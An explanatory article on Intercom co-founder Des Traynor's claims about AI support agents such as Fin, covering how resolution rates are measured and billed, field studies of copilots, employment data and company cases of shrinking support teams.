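# Des Traynor on what AI agents mean for customer support jobs

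## Who Des Traynor is and how his company's AI agent does support work

Des Traynor is an Irish software entrepreneur and a co-founder of Intercom, a customer-service software company now called Fin after its best-known product. Fin is an AI agent, a program built on a language model that talks with customers and carries out tasks for them, such as refunds. Companies have Fin try to handle customers' questions before their support teams step in. Since 2023 Traynor has argued in podcasts and interviews that AI agents will take over most routine support work, support teams will shrink, and better-paid jobs will appear for people who run the AI. He has led a support team and thousands of companies use his product, but he also has a commercial stake in being right.

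### From help desk to AI agent

Traynor started Intercom in 2011 with Eoghan McCabe, Ciaran Lee and David Barrett, according to ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn*. Before that, according to RAISE Summit's *Des Traynor*, a speaker biography, he had worked as a software design consultant, lectured in computer science and done doctoral research on how to teach the subject better. He and McCabe had also founded Exceptional, a programming tools company that the hosting company Rackspace acquired. At Intercom he has led the product, marketing, content and customer support teams. SXSW London's *Des Traynor*, also a speaker biography, lists him as Chief Strategy Officer, in charge of research and development in Dublin and London.

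Fin came out of that research group. In Sacra's *Eoghan McCabe & Des Traynor, CEO and CSO of Intercom*, McCabe said the company's AI work started from the bottom up, and recalled an excited weekend text from Traynor about a bot the team had built.

Traynor told John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe and host of the podcast Cheeky Pint, that Intercom's growth had slowed by 2022, when McCabe came back as chief executive and narrowed the business to customer service. About ten weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within days Intercom was working on an AI version of its product. The company already had a small AI team and a working system for searching documents. It also had an earlier product, Resolution Bot, which Traynor considered good for its time, though AI itself was not yet ready. Intercom launched Fin in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released its GPT-4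 model.

Intercom gave its AI agent a separate name because buyers needed to judge it without their old picture of Intercom getting in the way, Traynor told Get the Shift, the newsletter of a company that runs AI conferences. Three years later the company took the agent's name for itself and kept "Intercom" for the help desk, the software support teams use to read and answer messages.

### How a support team worked before

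In a conventional support team, messages and calls join a queue. A human representative takes the next one and either resolves it or passes it on. Larger teams sort their representatives into tiers. The first tier takes whatever comes in, and specialists take the problems it can't solve.

In *Your support rep is also trapped in this call*, a Complex Systems interview with the writer Patrick McKenzie, Traynor described how a young company ends up with this arrangement. At first the founders and engineers answer customers themselves, and often fix the fault too. As the company grows, it sets working hours, workloads and quotas. Managers begin to track handling time, the average time a representative spends on one conversation, and it becomes a target. Traynor gave the example of a call centre where staff answer the phone and hang up, because a very short call lowers the average.

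Customers also get passed around. For example, a customer reports that a feature doesn't work. Support finds that the customer's plan doesn't include the feature and hands the matter to the account manager. The account manager sees a contract question and sends it to the salesperson who closed the original deal, who sends it back. McKenzie, who once worked in customer support, added that it can take three days for the first person who reads a message to say that a specialist should look at it.

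According to Intercom's *Transformation in action*, the company's own support team also struggled to meet even modest response targets in 2022, and most customers had support only during business hours. A later case study by Fin reports that first responses took more than 24 hours in many cases.

Vendors sold the software for this work by the seat, so a company paid a subscription for each representative who used the help desk. Intercom still sells per-seat subscriptions and adds usage charges for AI, according to Sacra.

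### One conversation through Fin

Traynor said on Cheeky Pint that most support conversations open with "This is broken" rather than a clear statement of the problem. If a premium subscriber to a music service types "This is broken" while looking at a playlist page with an error message, Fin starts with the customer's name, plan, page and error, which it gets from the company's systems. That context matters because people give up if they have to answer many questions first.

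Fin then searches the company's help articles and other documents, ranks the passages by relevance and gives the best ones to a language model, which writes a reply from them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to base the reply on what the company has written and keep the model from filling gaps from its general training. If the message is still too vague, Fin sends a clarifying question.

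Search alone is not enough to answer many support questions. Traynor gives the example of a dentist who asks whether Stripe would suit a dental practice. Stripe's website probably has no page about dentists, so a crude bot restricted to its documents would answer no. To give a useful reply, the bot has to infer that Stripe could suit the practice because the practice is a business and Stripe serves businesses. The hard part is allowing such inferences without letting the software promise things the company doesn't offer. Traynor counted this as one of about 27 components in Fin. Another component checks whether the conversation should go to a person.

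Some requests require an action as well as an answer. For these, a company can write a set of steps for Fin to follow, called a Procedure, for instance to troubleshoot a technical fault. A Procedure can complete the request or end in a planned handover to a representative. Outside Procedures, Fin hands over when it can't resolve the question, when the customer asks for a person or shows frustration, or when the company has a rule that sends certain topics straight to its staff.

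### What counts as a resolution

Three rates measure how much of the work the AI agent does. The involvement rate is the share of all incoming conversations in which the agent takes part. The resolution rate is the share of those conversations that it closes without a person. Multiplying the two gives the automation rate, the share of all incoming conversations that the agent closes without a person. Intercom's *Fin AI Agent automation rate* recommends this rate to managers as the main measure.

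The company's own support team makes a convenient example. At the end of November 2025, according to Fin's *Sunday Edition #15* (2026), the AI agent took part in 97% of the team's conversations and resolved 83% of them:

0.97 × 0.83 ≈ 0.81

Out of 1,000 conversations, then, Fin took part in 970 and resolved about 805. It took part in about 165 without resolving them and had no part in the other 30. Fin has since raised the figure for its own team to 83%. That team has every reason to make the product look good and works close to the people who built it, so its result shows what a very committed user can reach.

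Beth-Ann Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the company's help page on billing, that a conversation can count as "resolved" in two ways. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies with something like "that helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more. That customer may have been satisfied or may have given up. Sher says that even a customer who leaves frustrated with Fin's answer counts as an assumed resolution, which the company using Fin pays for.

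As a safeguard, Fin takes a resolution off the count and the bill if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. A customer who goes silent after a clarifying question doesn't count either, since Fin had not yet given an answer. But the deduction Sher describes depends on a return to the *same* conversation, and a disappointed customer might instead telephone, ask a friend, or cancel. More oddly, where a company has set Fin to collect details before a handover, a customer who asks for a person but doesn't supply the details can still be counted as resolved.

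Intercom customers have complained. On the company's user forum, bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, objected to how it counts resolutions. Intercom's staff replied that presenters at a company event had wrongly said that a reply from a representative would cancel the charge. The charge is cancelled when the customer asks for more help.

Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent reporting* that managers who use Fin can see confirmed and assumed resolutions separately in their reports. The averages that the company advertises combine the two into a single number, so an outsider can't tell how much of the total was assumed because customers didn't reply.

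### Fin's figures since 2023

That single number has climbed steeply.

| Date | Average resolution rate | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (launch) | about 25% | Traynor, on Cheeky Pint |
| September 2025 | 65% | Traynor, on Cheeky Pint |
| December 2025 | 67% | Traynor, on Complex Systems |
| Mid-2026 | over 70% | Get the Shift, after an interview with Traynor |
| September 2026 | 76% | Salesforce, Fin's new owner |

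Between the launch and the 2025 figures, Intercom's *Meet Fin 2* advertised an average of 51% for the second version of the product. All these numbers come from the seller, and they don't all measure quite the same thing. Traynor's 65% was what a new customer could expect after 30 days. He mentioned the 67% in passing while paraphrasing a question that customers ask him. Intercom's *You need more than a support chatbot, you need Fin AI Agent* presents the 76% as an "out of the box" average. The upward trend is hard to doubt, since the product and the language models behind it both improved a great deal over these years, but differences of a few points between neighbouring rows mean little.

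The latest figure, 76%, is also easy to overinterpret because it has been reported as two different rates. When Salesforce (2026) announced its purchase of the company in June, it wrote that AI agents resolved on average 76% of "support volume", which would be an automation rate. In its September announcement, the same 76% was a resolution rate. The two rates are equal only if Fin takes part in every conversation, and it usually doesn't. According to benchmarks that Fin published in May 2026, it was involved in 91% of conversations among its ten best-performing customers in each of 15 industries. Even at that level, a 76% resolution rate would automate about 69% of all conversations. A company that tries Fin only on its website chat, and leaves email and phone to people, would automate far less.

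### Who profits when the software answers

Fin's list price is $0.99 for each conversation it resolves over chat or email, with separate terms for voice and for very large volumes. There is normally no charge when a customer asks for a person. The same price applies when Fin completes a Procedure that ends in a planned handover, so the company sometimes gets paid for a conversation that a representative finishes. Mostly, though, its income from Fin rises as the software closes more conversations that representatives would otherwise have answered. Its income from seats falls when a customer has fewer representatives and so needs fewer licences. Companies can also run Fin on another vendor's help desk without buying any seats.

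Traynor invited Collison to work out Fin's revenue from its price and volume. In September 2025 Fin was resolving about a million conversations a week, which at list price comes to about $50 million a year. By June 2026 it was resolving more than two million a week, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce Acquires Fin and Leaves Us Reading Between the Agentic Lines* (2026), which comes to roughly $100 million a year. The company put its total recurring revenue at $400 million. Discounts for large customers would lower these estimates of Fin's revenue. Still, when Traynor predicts that AI agents will handle most support, he is also predicting that his company's newest source of income will keep growing.

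Traynor said on Complex Systems that one of the most common reactions he hears from prospective customers is worry about what to do with their existing support team. He therefore has a reason to describe a future for the staff that a manager can accept, as well as a reason to stress how much work the software can do. His forecasts of smaller teams and better jobs both help to sell Fin. Both could still be true, but figures from outside the company should count for more than his own.

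In June 2026, Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, agreed to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion. The Irish Times' *Salesforce to buy Irish-founded tech firm Fin for $3.6bn* (2026) ranked the deal among the biggest sales of a technology firm with Irish founders. Salesforce had expected to complete the purchase between November and January, the last quarter of its financial year, but Dina (2026) reported in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* that it closed on September 10, 2026. Fin is now part of Salesforce's AI Labs and continues to serve its existing customers, alongside Agentforce, the AI agent platform Salesforce already had.

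McCabe wrote on Intercom's website in June that he and Traynor would join Salesforce when the sale closed. In its closing announcement, Salesforce (2026) named McCabe as Fin's chief executive and did not mention Traynor, whose last published title is Chief Strategy Officer of Fin.

### His main statements on jobs

Traynor has returned to the future of support work over three years, during which Fin's average resolution rate roughly tripled. His main public statements bearing on jobs are these:

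- 2023: *Intercom on Product*, the company's own podcast
- 2023: a joint interview with McCabe for Sacra, a firm that researches private companies
- 2025: *Orbit*, the podcast of the investment firm Hg
- September 2025: *Cheeky Pint*, with John Collison
- January 2026: *Complex Systems*, with Patrick McKenzie, recorded in December 2025
- Mid-2026: *The AI Revolution Show*, recorded in London

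## Which support work shrinks and what is left for people

In one day, a customer support representative may reset passwords, trace a missing parcel, calm an angry customer and report a fault to the engineers. Software can take over one of these tasks without taking over the job, so the share of conversations an AI agent handles doesn't translate directly into a share of jobs lost. Traynor said on Intercom's podcast in spring 2023 that he thought the least likely outcome was that AI would answer some percentage of questions and support employment would fall by exactly that percentage.

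### Removing a conversation or speeding it up

His account of which tasks go starts from a rough formula that he gave to Sacra in 2023:

reply time ≈ conversations × handling time ÷ representatives

Suppose 600 conversations reach a team of 20, and each takes ten minutes. The team needs about five hours to clear the queue. Hiring would shorten the wait, but a company that earns little from each customer can't afford many more people.

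A copilot, which drafts replies for a representative to send, lowers handling time. An AI agent that closes conversations by itself lowers the number of conversations that reach the team. Traynor called the second effect "a much bigger prize". Even if a copilot made people ten times faster, he argued, their workload would still rise and fall with the number of customers writing in.

Halving either the number of conversations or the handling time cuts the 300 minutes to 150, so the formula alone doesn't show which method is better. Traynor's argument depends on how far each number can fall. Handling time never reaches zero because someone has to read a draft before sending it, while a conversation that the AI agent closes takes none of the team's time. But the formula uses a single average handling time. If the AI agent mostly closes the quick conversations, removing half of all conversations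 removes less than half of the work.

### From helping to doing the whole job

In biographypod's *SaaS is dead*, an interview recorded in January 2026, Traynor said that AI first makes people faster at their work, then takes over part of a job, and finally does all of it, with each phase harder to build than the last. Intercom started with the easiest phase in January 2023, with help desk tools that summarised conversations and changed the tone of replies. Fin followed two months later and took over part of the job. According to Hg's *Refounding in the face of AI with Des Traynor of Intercom*, he predicted that AI may soon handle 60–80% of support volume.

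The phases overlap in practice. Traynor said on Complex Systems that in the best deployments, Fin resolves what it can and then acts as a copilot for the person who takes the rest. Progress also slows as Fin resolves more. He told biographypod that going from resolving 55% of conversations to 60% might take seven months, because each additional percent contains harder questions.

"The whole job" is imprecise. An AI agent that handles a conversation from start to finish has done a whole task, but a representative's job may also include work that never appears as a conversation, such as training colleagues or pressing engineers to fix a recurring fault.

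### What goes and what stays

Traynor expects the work of answering repetitive front-line questions to shrink most. McCabe, his co-founder, told Sacra that at delivery companies such as DoorDash, about 87% of support requests concern roughly 16 problems. Traynor doesn't think people add much to such answers. He described representatives who skim a message, spot the word "password" and paste in the standard reset instructions.

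Traynor also expects less scheduling work. A large support team needs enough people for each language, time zone and product line, with cover for holidays, and some staff do little except arrange this. He said these problems "go away" when a company switches on the AI agent. That is too strong if the company still promises customers that they can reach a person. When Fin can't help a Portuguese speaker at three in the morning, the customer has to wait unless a Portuguese-speaking representative is on shift.

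Across his interviews he has left several kinds of work to people:

- Urgent or emotional cases, such as a furious customer who needs to talk to someone. With the routine questions gone, he argued, more companies could afford to offer phone calls.
- Unclear problems, such as a customer who suspects that something isn't working but can't say what it should be doing.
- Approvals that need a named person, for instance where a regulated company must record who agreed to a refund.
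- Proactive help, in which the team contacts customers before they complain. Traynor's comparison was a restaurant, where staff wouldn't just watch a guest sit at a table for hours.

By Traynor's own account, some emotional cases can suit an AI agent. A payday lender that uses Fin told Intercom that borrowers were more open with the AI agent about payments they might miss. Customers who are embarrassed may prefer software, though angry ones may still want a person.

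People also get the questions that are new to the AI agent. Traynor wants the support team to be "first and last", meaning that a representative answers a new question once and the AI agent handles it from then on. Suppose a shop ends its Black Friday discount and nobody updates the help articles. A customer asks about the coupon, and Fin can't answer. A representative replies, then confirms the answer for Fin to use with the next customer.

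This works well for questions with a general answer, but less well for a parcel stuck at the German border over unpaid tax, another of Traynor's examples, because the next stuck parcel may need someone to look into it again. The method also requires a company to write down what it does. Traynor said unwritten policies were one reason he had seen no transformational use of Fin in government. New questions also keep arriving because products and policies change.

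### How the boundary has moved

In spring 2023 Traynor thought ticket work was safe for "a few more years", though he added that he had learned never to say never about AI. He used "tickets" to mean long-running problems that pass between several people, who may have to verify the customer's identity or approve a change before anyone can reply. By late 2025 he was describing simple questions and answers as the early stage of AI support, and Fin was taking orders, issuing refunds, changing names and updating accounts.

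His forecast had lasted about two and a half years. But refunds are among the easier tickets, because Fin has to find the company's refund policy, read it and apply it. A fault that takes an engineer, an account manager and a week of follow-up is much closer to what he described in 2023, and none of his 2025 examples is that complicated.

Fin now also handles some unclear problems by asking clarifying questions. Traynor had earlier assigned proactive help to the support team, but in January 2026 he described an AI agent that would notice a customer moving the mouse aimlessly around a settings page and offer help. This was a product plan with no results yet. Approvals that must come from a named person will probably stay with people longer, because they depend on who is legally responsible, and a better language model doesn't change that.

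Traynor's advice has also changed. He used to tell startups to wait until they knew their customers before using Fin, but now he tells them to start with it. He said on Complex Systems that companies in general should try to do everything with AI and then work out where people add value. In 2023 his account of human work started with what people are good at, but by 2025 he was describing it as whatever was left after the AI agent had tried. His company gets paid when the agent succeeds.

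Employers still seem to expect AI and people to share the work. A review published in Fast Company found no support job postings in which the employer expected full automation. Nearly all the postings described AI handling routine questions while people checked its quality and improved the system. Job postings are a biased sample, though, since a company that no longer needs representatives has no reason to advertise for them.

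### Is the remaining work harder?

Traynor says the work left for people is harder, almost by definition, because any conversation that gets past Fin has something tricky about it. This is a selection effect, in which removing the easy cases makes the average case harder even if no individual case has changed.

In an invented example, a team receives 700 easy conversations that take four minutes each and 300 hard ones that take fifteen, so its average handling time is 7.3 minutes. An AI agent then closes 600 of the easy ones and 50 of the hard ones. The remaining 350 take almost twelve minutes on average, so a manager who still watches handling time might conclude that the staff have become slower. The AI agent has closed 65% of the conversations but saved only 43% of the working time.

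People still get some easy cases, because a customer asks for a person or a company rule requires one. Other cases are hard for reasons that aren't only technical. McKenzie, who interviewed Traynor for Complex Systems, recalled from his own time in support that the hardest problems sometimes come from the most difficult people. He said companies already struggle to keep their most senior representatives because those people spend years constantly dealing with urgent problems. He hopes AI will take over much of that work too and let them act more like consultants.

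On Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, customers talk to a chatbot first and reach a representative if it fails. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, analysed 2.56 million chats that reached a representative. The average chat lasted almost eight minutes, and representatives typically handled two or three at once. In 38% of cases the customer came back with the same issue within three days. Customers rated only about 15% of chats. Before the researchers' experiment began, 35% of those ratings were one or two stars out of five.

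These representatives had a demanding job, but the researchers had no comparison group working without a chatbot, so they can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the selection effect. All the representatives had also been in the job for less than a year, and newcomers might find the same queue harder than veterans would.

### What copilots do for representatives

The best-known field study of people who get help from AI is *Generative AI at Work*. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 representatives as a company gave them a copilot in stages, which let the researchers compare people who already had the tool with people still waiting for it. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that, in the 2023 version of the study, representatives with the copilot resolved about 14% more issues per hour. *Empowering Business Transformation*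 (2023), a literature review, reports that newer and less skilled people gained most, while the most skilled gained little. Fewer representatives quit, too, which suggests that the copilot made the job more bearable.

The gains for newcomers support another of Traynor's claims. He says new representatives may need two or three months before they can handle much of the queue for a complex product, and that a good copilot shortens this considerably.

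Ni and colleagues ran a four-week randomised experiment on Taobao in early 2024. Alibaba gave a copilot to 2,895 representatives, and another 3,045 worked without it. The copilot suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Representatives could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

| Measure | Effect of giving representatives the copilot |
|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 7.9% shorter |
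| Length of the whole chat | 1.1% shorter |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.04 points higher |
| Share of ratings with one or two stars | 1.2 percentage points lower |
| Customers returning with the same issue within three days | no detectable change |

These effects are small partly because representatives used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. The researchers estimate that the effects of actual use were roughly four times as large, but even then repeat contacts didn't fall. They attribute this to Alibaba not having changed its rules about what representatives may offer. The copilot helped representatives reach the permitted answer faster, but customers still came back when that answer didn't solve their problem.

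The effect of access to the copilot varied with representatives' earlier ratings. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points among the lowest-rated fifth, but among the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points. These top performers, from a group averaging about four months' experience, used the copilot least. When they did use it, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly later in a conversation. Ni and colleagues think this broke the flow of their work, but don't consider it proved.

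Some of the apparent levelling may not be due to the copilot, because people with extreme scores tend to move closer to the average when measured again. A comparison with similar people who had no copilot should remove this effect. Yet the estimated gain for the bottom fifth is about as large as their entire before-and-after rise of 0.80 points, as if the comparison had removed none of it.

### When the AI agent answers alone

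Neither study can show what happens when no representative is involved. With a copilot, a person still handles every conversation, so representatives get the same mix of cases rather than a harder one. The person can also stop a bad answer, although the Taobao representatives did not screen the copilot's suggestions strictly. The bottom fifth of them used 40% of suggestions when the copilot's diagnosis matched the category they finally recorded, and 37% when it didn't. The experiment tested a tool from early 2024, well before AI agents could do what they do now.

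A later experiment at Alibaba comes closer to the situation Traynor describes. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) examines AI that acts with people stepping in, and separates cases with no escalation from technical escalations, emotional escalations and those that a person initiated. Researchers can use these groups to study whether an upset customer and a technical fault call for different kinds of human help. Testing the claim about harder work requires a separate comparison of handling time, stress and resignations among similar representatives, some working behind an AI agent and some without one.

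Clara Shih led Salesforce's AI business when it launched Agentforce, and later built customer service agents at Meta. In Platformer's *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*, she said she had once believed that automating routine tasks would free support staff for complex problems and relationships with customers. That had been "a little true", she said, but "primarily not been true". She gave no figures, and she has a reason to stress the danger because she now runs a nonprofit for entry-level workers. But she was also contradicting a claim that had helped sell her own products. Drawing on the economist David Autor, she counts customer service among the occupations where AI takes over so many tasks that it displaces some of the workers.

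## How far support teams shrink, and how

On Intercom's podcast in spring 2023, Traynor said AI would change "maybe the size of your team, and certainly the shape of your team", but that he didn't know how it would turn out. Paul Adams, Intercom's chief product officer, said in the same episode that he thought teams would get smaller. By December 2025 Traynor was more definite about size, saying on Complex Systems that "the support orgs are still smaller" and that Intercom would never hide that.

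In the founders' joint interview with Sacra in 2023, McCabe said "We're not going to replace humans" and predicted that big teams would teach the bots. He also thought a company might need "about the same size-ish support team", because customers who get good answers ask more questions.

According to Hg, Traynor forecast in 2025 that AI may soon handle 60–80% of support volume, and described "the largest change in how labour is applied in most businesses". The forecast doesn't cover how many people support teams would still need.

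When Intercom set Fin's price, it had to guess how much support teams would shrink. Traynor told Cheeky Pint that the company assumed automating 25% of the work would mean 25% fewer seats, or at least slower growth in seats. He had called this one-for-one result the least likely in 2023, though a company has good reason to plan for a bad case. The published transcript is garbled where he says whether it happened ("it has improved out this way fully"), so the outcome is unclear.

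### Letting people leave

Traynor advises managers who worry about their existing staff to wait. "If you literally just stop hiring for a year, watch what happens," he said on Complex Systems. Support teams lose a large share of their people each year. Some go to sales or product jobs, some become managers, and the rest tend to burn out.

In a panel discussion from about 2024, published in Asplund's *How AI is transforming B2B SaaS*, Traynor put attrition at 30–40% a year. He said that even companies with a very successful Fin rollout are slower to replace people who leave, rather than calling a meeting and firing the support team.

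Attrition is gentler than a layoff, but the company doesn't choose who leaves. McKenzie told Traynor that the most capable representatives often move into product or engineering, so a team that relies on attrition may lose its best people just as its cases get harder. If many employers freeze hiring at once, representatives also have fewer jobs to leave for, and attrition may fall when companies are counting on it.

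The Bureau of Labor Statistics' job profile *Customer Service Representatives* projects about 289,500 US openings a year, all to replace people who move to other occupations or stop working. That is about 11% of the 2,666,000 jobs in 2025. Someone who moves between companies' support teams counts towards Traynor's 30–40% but not towards this 11%. One company can therefore lose a third of its team in a year without firing anyone, but the occupation as a whole can't shrink that fast without layoffs.

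### More questions, but for whom?

Traynor has noticed that when Fin answers one question well, customers often come back with five more. He thinks they would feel awkward asking one representative so many. Collison called this induced demand, meaning that people ask more questions because answers have become quick and easy to get.

McCabe's prediction of a same-sized team relied on this effect, but the effect protects jobs only if the extra questions reach people. Traynor's example is a customer who asks how to filter a report and gets an answer in six seconds. The question adds to the total number of conversations and to Fin's resolutions, but the support team never sees it.

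The company's own support team shows how this can work out. According to Fin, demand on that team has risen by nearly 300% since it introduced the AI agent, which now automates 83% of the volume. If people answered everything before, they now handle about two-thirds as many conversations as they used to:

4 × (1 − 0.83) = 0.68

Some of that growth came from launching more complicated features and opening support to trial customers and website visitors, rather than from induced demand. Fin says it avoided adding more than 100 people, which it values at $7.5–9 million a year. But some customers only asked because the answer was instant, and without Fin the company wouldn't have needed to hire anyone for those questions. Fin says only that the team grew less than demand, not that it shrank.

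Tutova (2026) reported a more extreme example of the same effect in *Zendesk CEO*, an article for Fortune. Tom Eggemeier, who runs the help desk company Zendesk, said he had contacted companies about ten times in one week, more than in the past year. He thinks most interactions in 2027 could be between AI agents. That would multiply the number of conversations while giving support teams little or no extra work.

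### Cheaper service and the lump of labour

Traynor also expects companies to offer more service as it gets cheaper. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. In 2023 Traynor said that customers who reach a person might come to expect at least a video call with screen sharing, and that support could become a source of profit.

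The software's answers have become cheap, but an hour of a representative's time costs as much as before, so a company that wants more service may buy it from the AI agent. It could also spend the savings on people, as Fin's support team did when it added outbound phone support and a group that advises smaller customers. Fin reports that usage and additional spending almost doubled among the accounts that engaged with this group. But Fin compared them with accounts that never replied, and customers who accept an offer of advice were probably keener from the start.

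Traynor's broadest argument is that people who fear for jobs commit the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so every task a machine takes leaves less for people. He said that one spreadsheet could now do the work of a 1960s office floor where 300 people worked on paper, yet office floors are still full. Adams made a similar point about vacuum cleaners, which raised standards of cleanliness and so left plenty of cleaning to do.

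Traynor can be right about the lump of labour fallacy and support teams can still shrink, because the fallacy concerns the total amount of work, not the amount in any particular occupation. The office floors may be full, but of people doing different jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects 5.9 million more US jobs in total between 2025 and 2035, but 141,800 fewer for customer service representatives.

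### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much these effects matter. The numbers are illustrative. On Cheeky Pint, Traynor supposed that a representative handles 20 conversations a day, or 400 a month:

representatives needed = conversations × (1 − share automated) × relative handling time ÷ 400

Relative handling time compares the cases left for people with the old average, so 2 means that they take twice as long. For a company with 10,000 conversations a month:

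| Situation | Calculation | Representatives needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 ÷ 400 | 25 |
| The AI agent closes 67% | 3,300 ÷ 400 | about 8 |
| The remaining cases also take twice as long | 3,300 × 2 ÷ 400 | 16 or 17 |
| Total volume also rises by half | 4,950 × 2 ÷ 400 | about 25 |

With the same share of questions automated, the company might need a third of its old team or all of it. But the last row holds only if the AI agent fails on the extra questions as often as on the old ones. If the agent answered all the extra questions, the team would stay at 16 or 17 people.

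The assumption that handling time doubles may also be too pessimistic. *Narrative Violation*, a newsletter from the venture capital firm a16z, uses data from Pylon, which sells support software to companies that serve other businesses. Requests that Pylon's AI sent straight to a representative took an average of 5.3 messages to resolve, compared with 3.9 in support without AI. If handling time rose by the same 36%, the team would need about 11 people.

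Traynor's 400 is only a round number. On Asplund's panel, he implied that 40 resolutions was a good day's work, twice the rate he used with Collison. Using the higher rate would halve every team in the table without changing their proportions.

A team of 25 that has 35% annual attrition and replaces no one who leaves shrinks to 16 in a year without layoffs. That is about the right size if the remaining cases take twice as long. If the company needs only 8 people, attrition takes more than two and a half years to get there. Until then, the company pays for both the AI agent and people it no longer needs, so it may well lay people off.

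### What the employment data show

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of customer service representatives to fall by about 5% between 2025 and 2035, a loss of roughly 14,000 jobs a year. Only cashiers and general office clerks are projected to lose more jobs. That loss is about a twentieth of the openings expected each year, so employers could make the reduction by leaving a few posts unfilled.

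A 5% fall in ten years is hard to reconcile with AI soon handling 60–80% of support, unless demand grows enormously. The forecasts differ partly because the occupation is much broader than Traynor's market, and includes people who help customers in shops and answer phones at insurance companies. The bureau also expects technology to gradually take over more tasks, whereas Traynor said in 2023 that AI would spread much faster than new car technology, because people keep a car for years but can start using AI online at once.

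Payroll records show a sharper change among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP data on 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month to track employment by age in occupations grouped by how much of the work AI could do. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

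The 19% covers all AI-exposed occupations, so it isn't an estimate for customer service alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also say they haven't shown that AI caused the gap. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap narrows when they account for education and is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines are concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

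Other researchers disagree about the cause:

- **Remote work:** *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study by Lambert and Schindler in which the apparent effect of AI becomes considerably weaker in some settings after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap when they do the same.
- **The economy:** *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a mismatch of skills.
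- **Survey data:** *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites earlier work by Chandar, one of the payroll study's own authors, who found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a national survey. But *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looked at young workers in the same survey and got a later result compatible with the size of the payroll gap.

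The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes national studies of Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. The best-known Danish study, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, covered 11 occupations, including customer support, and found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. Its data ended in 2024 and it looked mainly at workers who used chatbots themselves, so it is weak evidence about companies that let an AI agent answer their customers.

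### Outsourced call centres

Data from wealthy countries can also miss job losses elsewhere. Many American and European companies send support work to call centres in the Philippines and India, where outsourcing firms employ the representatives. In the Philippines, the industry association put the outsourcing workforce at about 1.8 million in 2024, including people who do other office work.

Traynor's attrition argument suits a software company with its own support team, whose representatives can move to sales or product jobs. An outsourcing firm has few such jobs. When a client starts using an AI agent, it buys fewer hours of support from the firm. The client can truthfully say that it hasn't fired anyone, even if the outsourcing firm has to lay people off.

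### What companies report

Salesforce, which now owns Fin, made one of the largest cuts. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in September 2025 that he had reduced support from 9,000 people to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. The company then said it no longer had to fill vacated support engineer jobs and had moved hundreds of people to other departments. That fits Traynor's account, but hundreds of transfers don't explain a reduction of about 4,000. Salesforce also sells the AI agent it credited with the reduction.

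Klarna, the Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time representatives. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach one, but it kept the AI assistant.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to reverse its job cuts faster. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs weren't redundant, and let the staff stay. The bank had announced the cuts before it knew how much work would remain, which is an argument for Traynor's slower method.

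Software companies give very different figures for how much of the work AI does. Eggemeier told Tutova in November 2026 that AI agents resolve 80–90% of interactions at Zendesk's most advanced customers. a16z, citing Pylon's data, reports that AI resolves about 15% of requests from start to finish at companies that serve other businesses and 35% at companies that serve consumers. In the example above, before allowing for harder cases, 15% automation would leave 21 of the 25 representatives, and 85% would leave about 4.

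The figures differ partly because Eggemeier described his best customers, while a16z gave averages. Each figure also suits the company that supplied it. Zendesk charges for resolved issues, while Pylon's chief executive argues that most of the opportunity is in helping support teams work faster.

Intercom's *New research* looked at 166 interviews the company held with customers and potential customers in 2025. In 46 of them (28%), people mentioned an effect of AI on headcount or hiring. Some companies were aiming for cuts of 10–50%. Intercom summarizes this as 28% seeing hiring freezes, slowdowns or attrition among front-line staff, but the category also included changes to shifts, and a few companies were still growing. An AI model sorted the interviews by what people happened to mention, so the other 72% may include companies with cuts that nobody brought up.

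The research firm Gartner, which doesn't sell AI agents, got a similar result. In an October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders, only about 20% said they had reduced staff because of AI. More than half said staffing was stable while they handled more customers. Earlier that year Gartner predicted that half of the companies planning large cuts to their service staff would abandon those plans by 2027.

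Some support teams have shrunk, though most have not yet. Many companies seem to be using AI to take on more work with the same number of people, and only a minority have made large cuts.

### The people who are never hired

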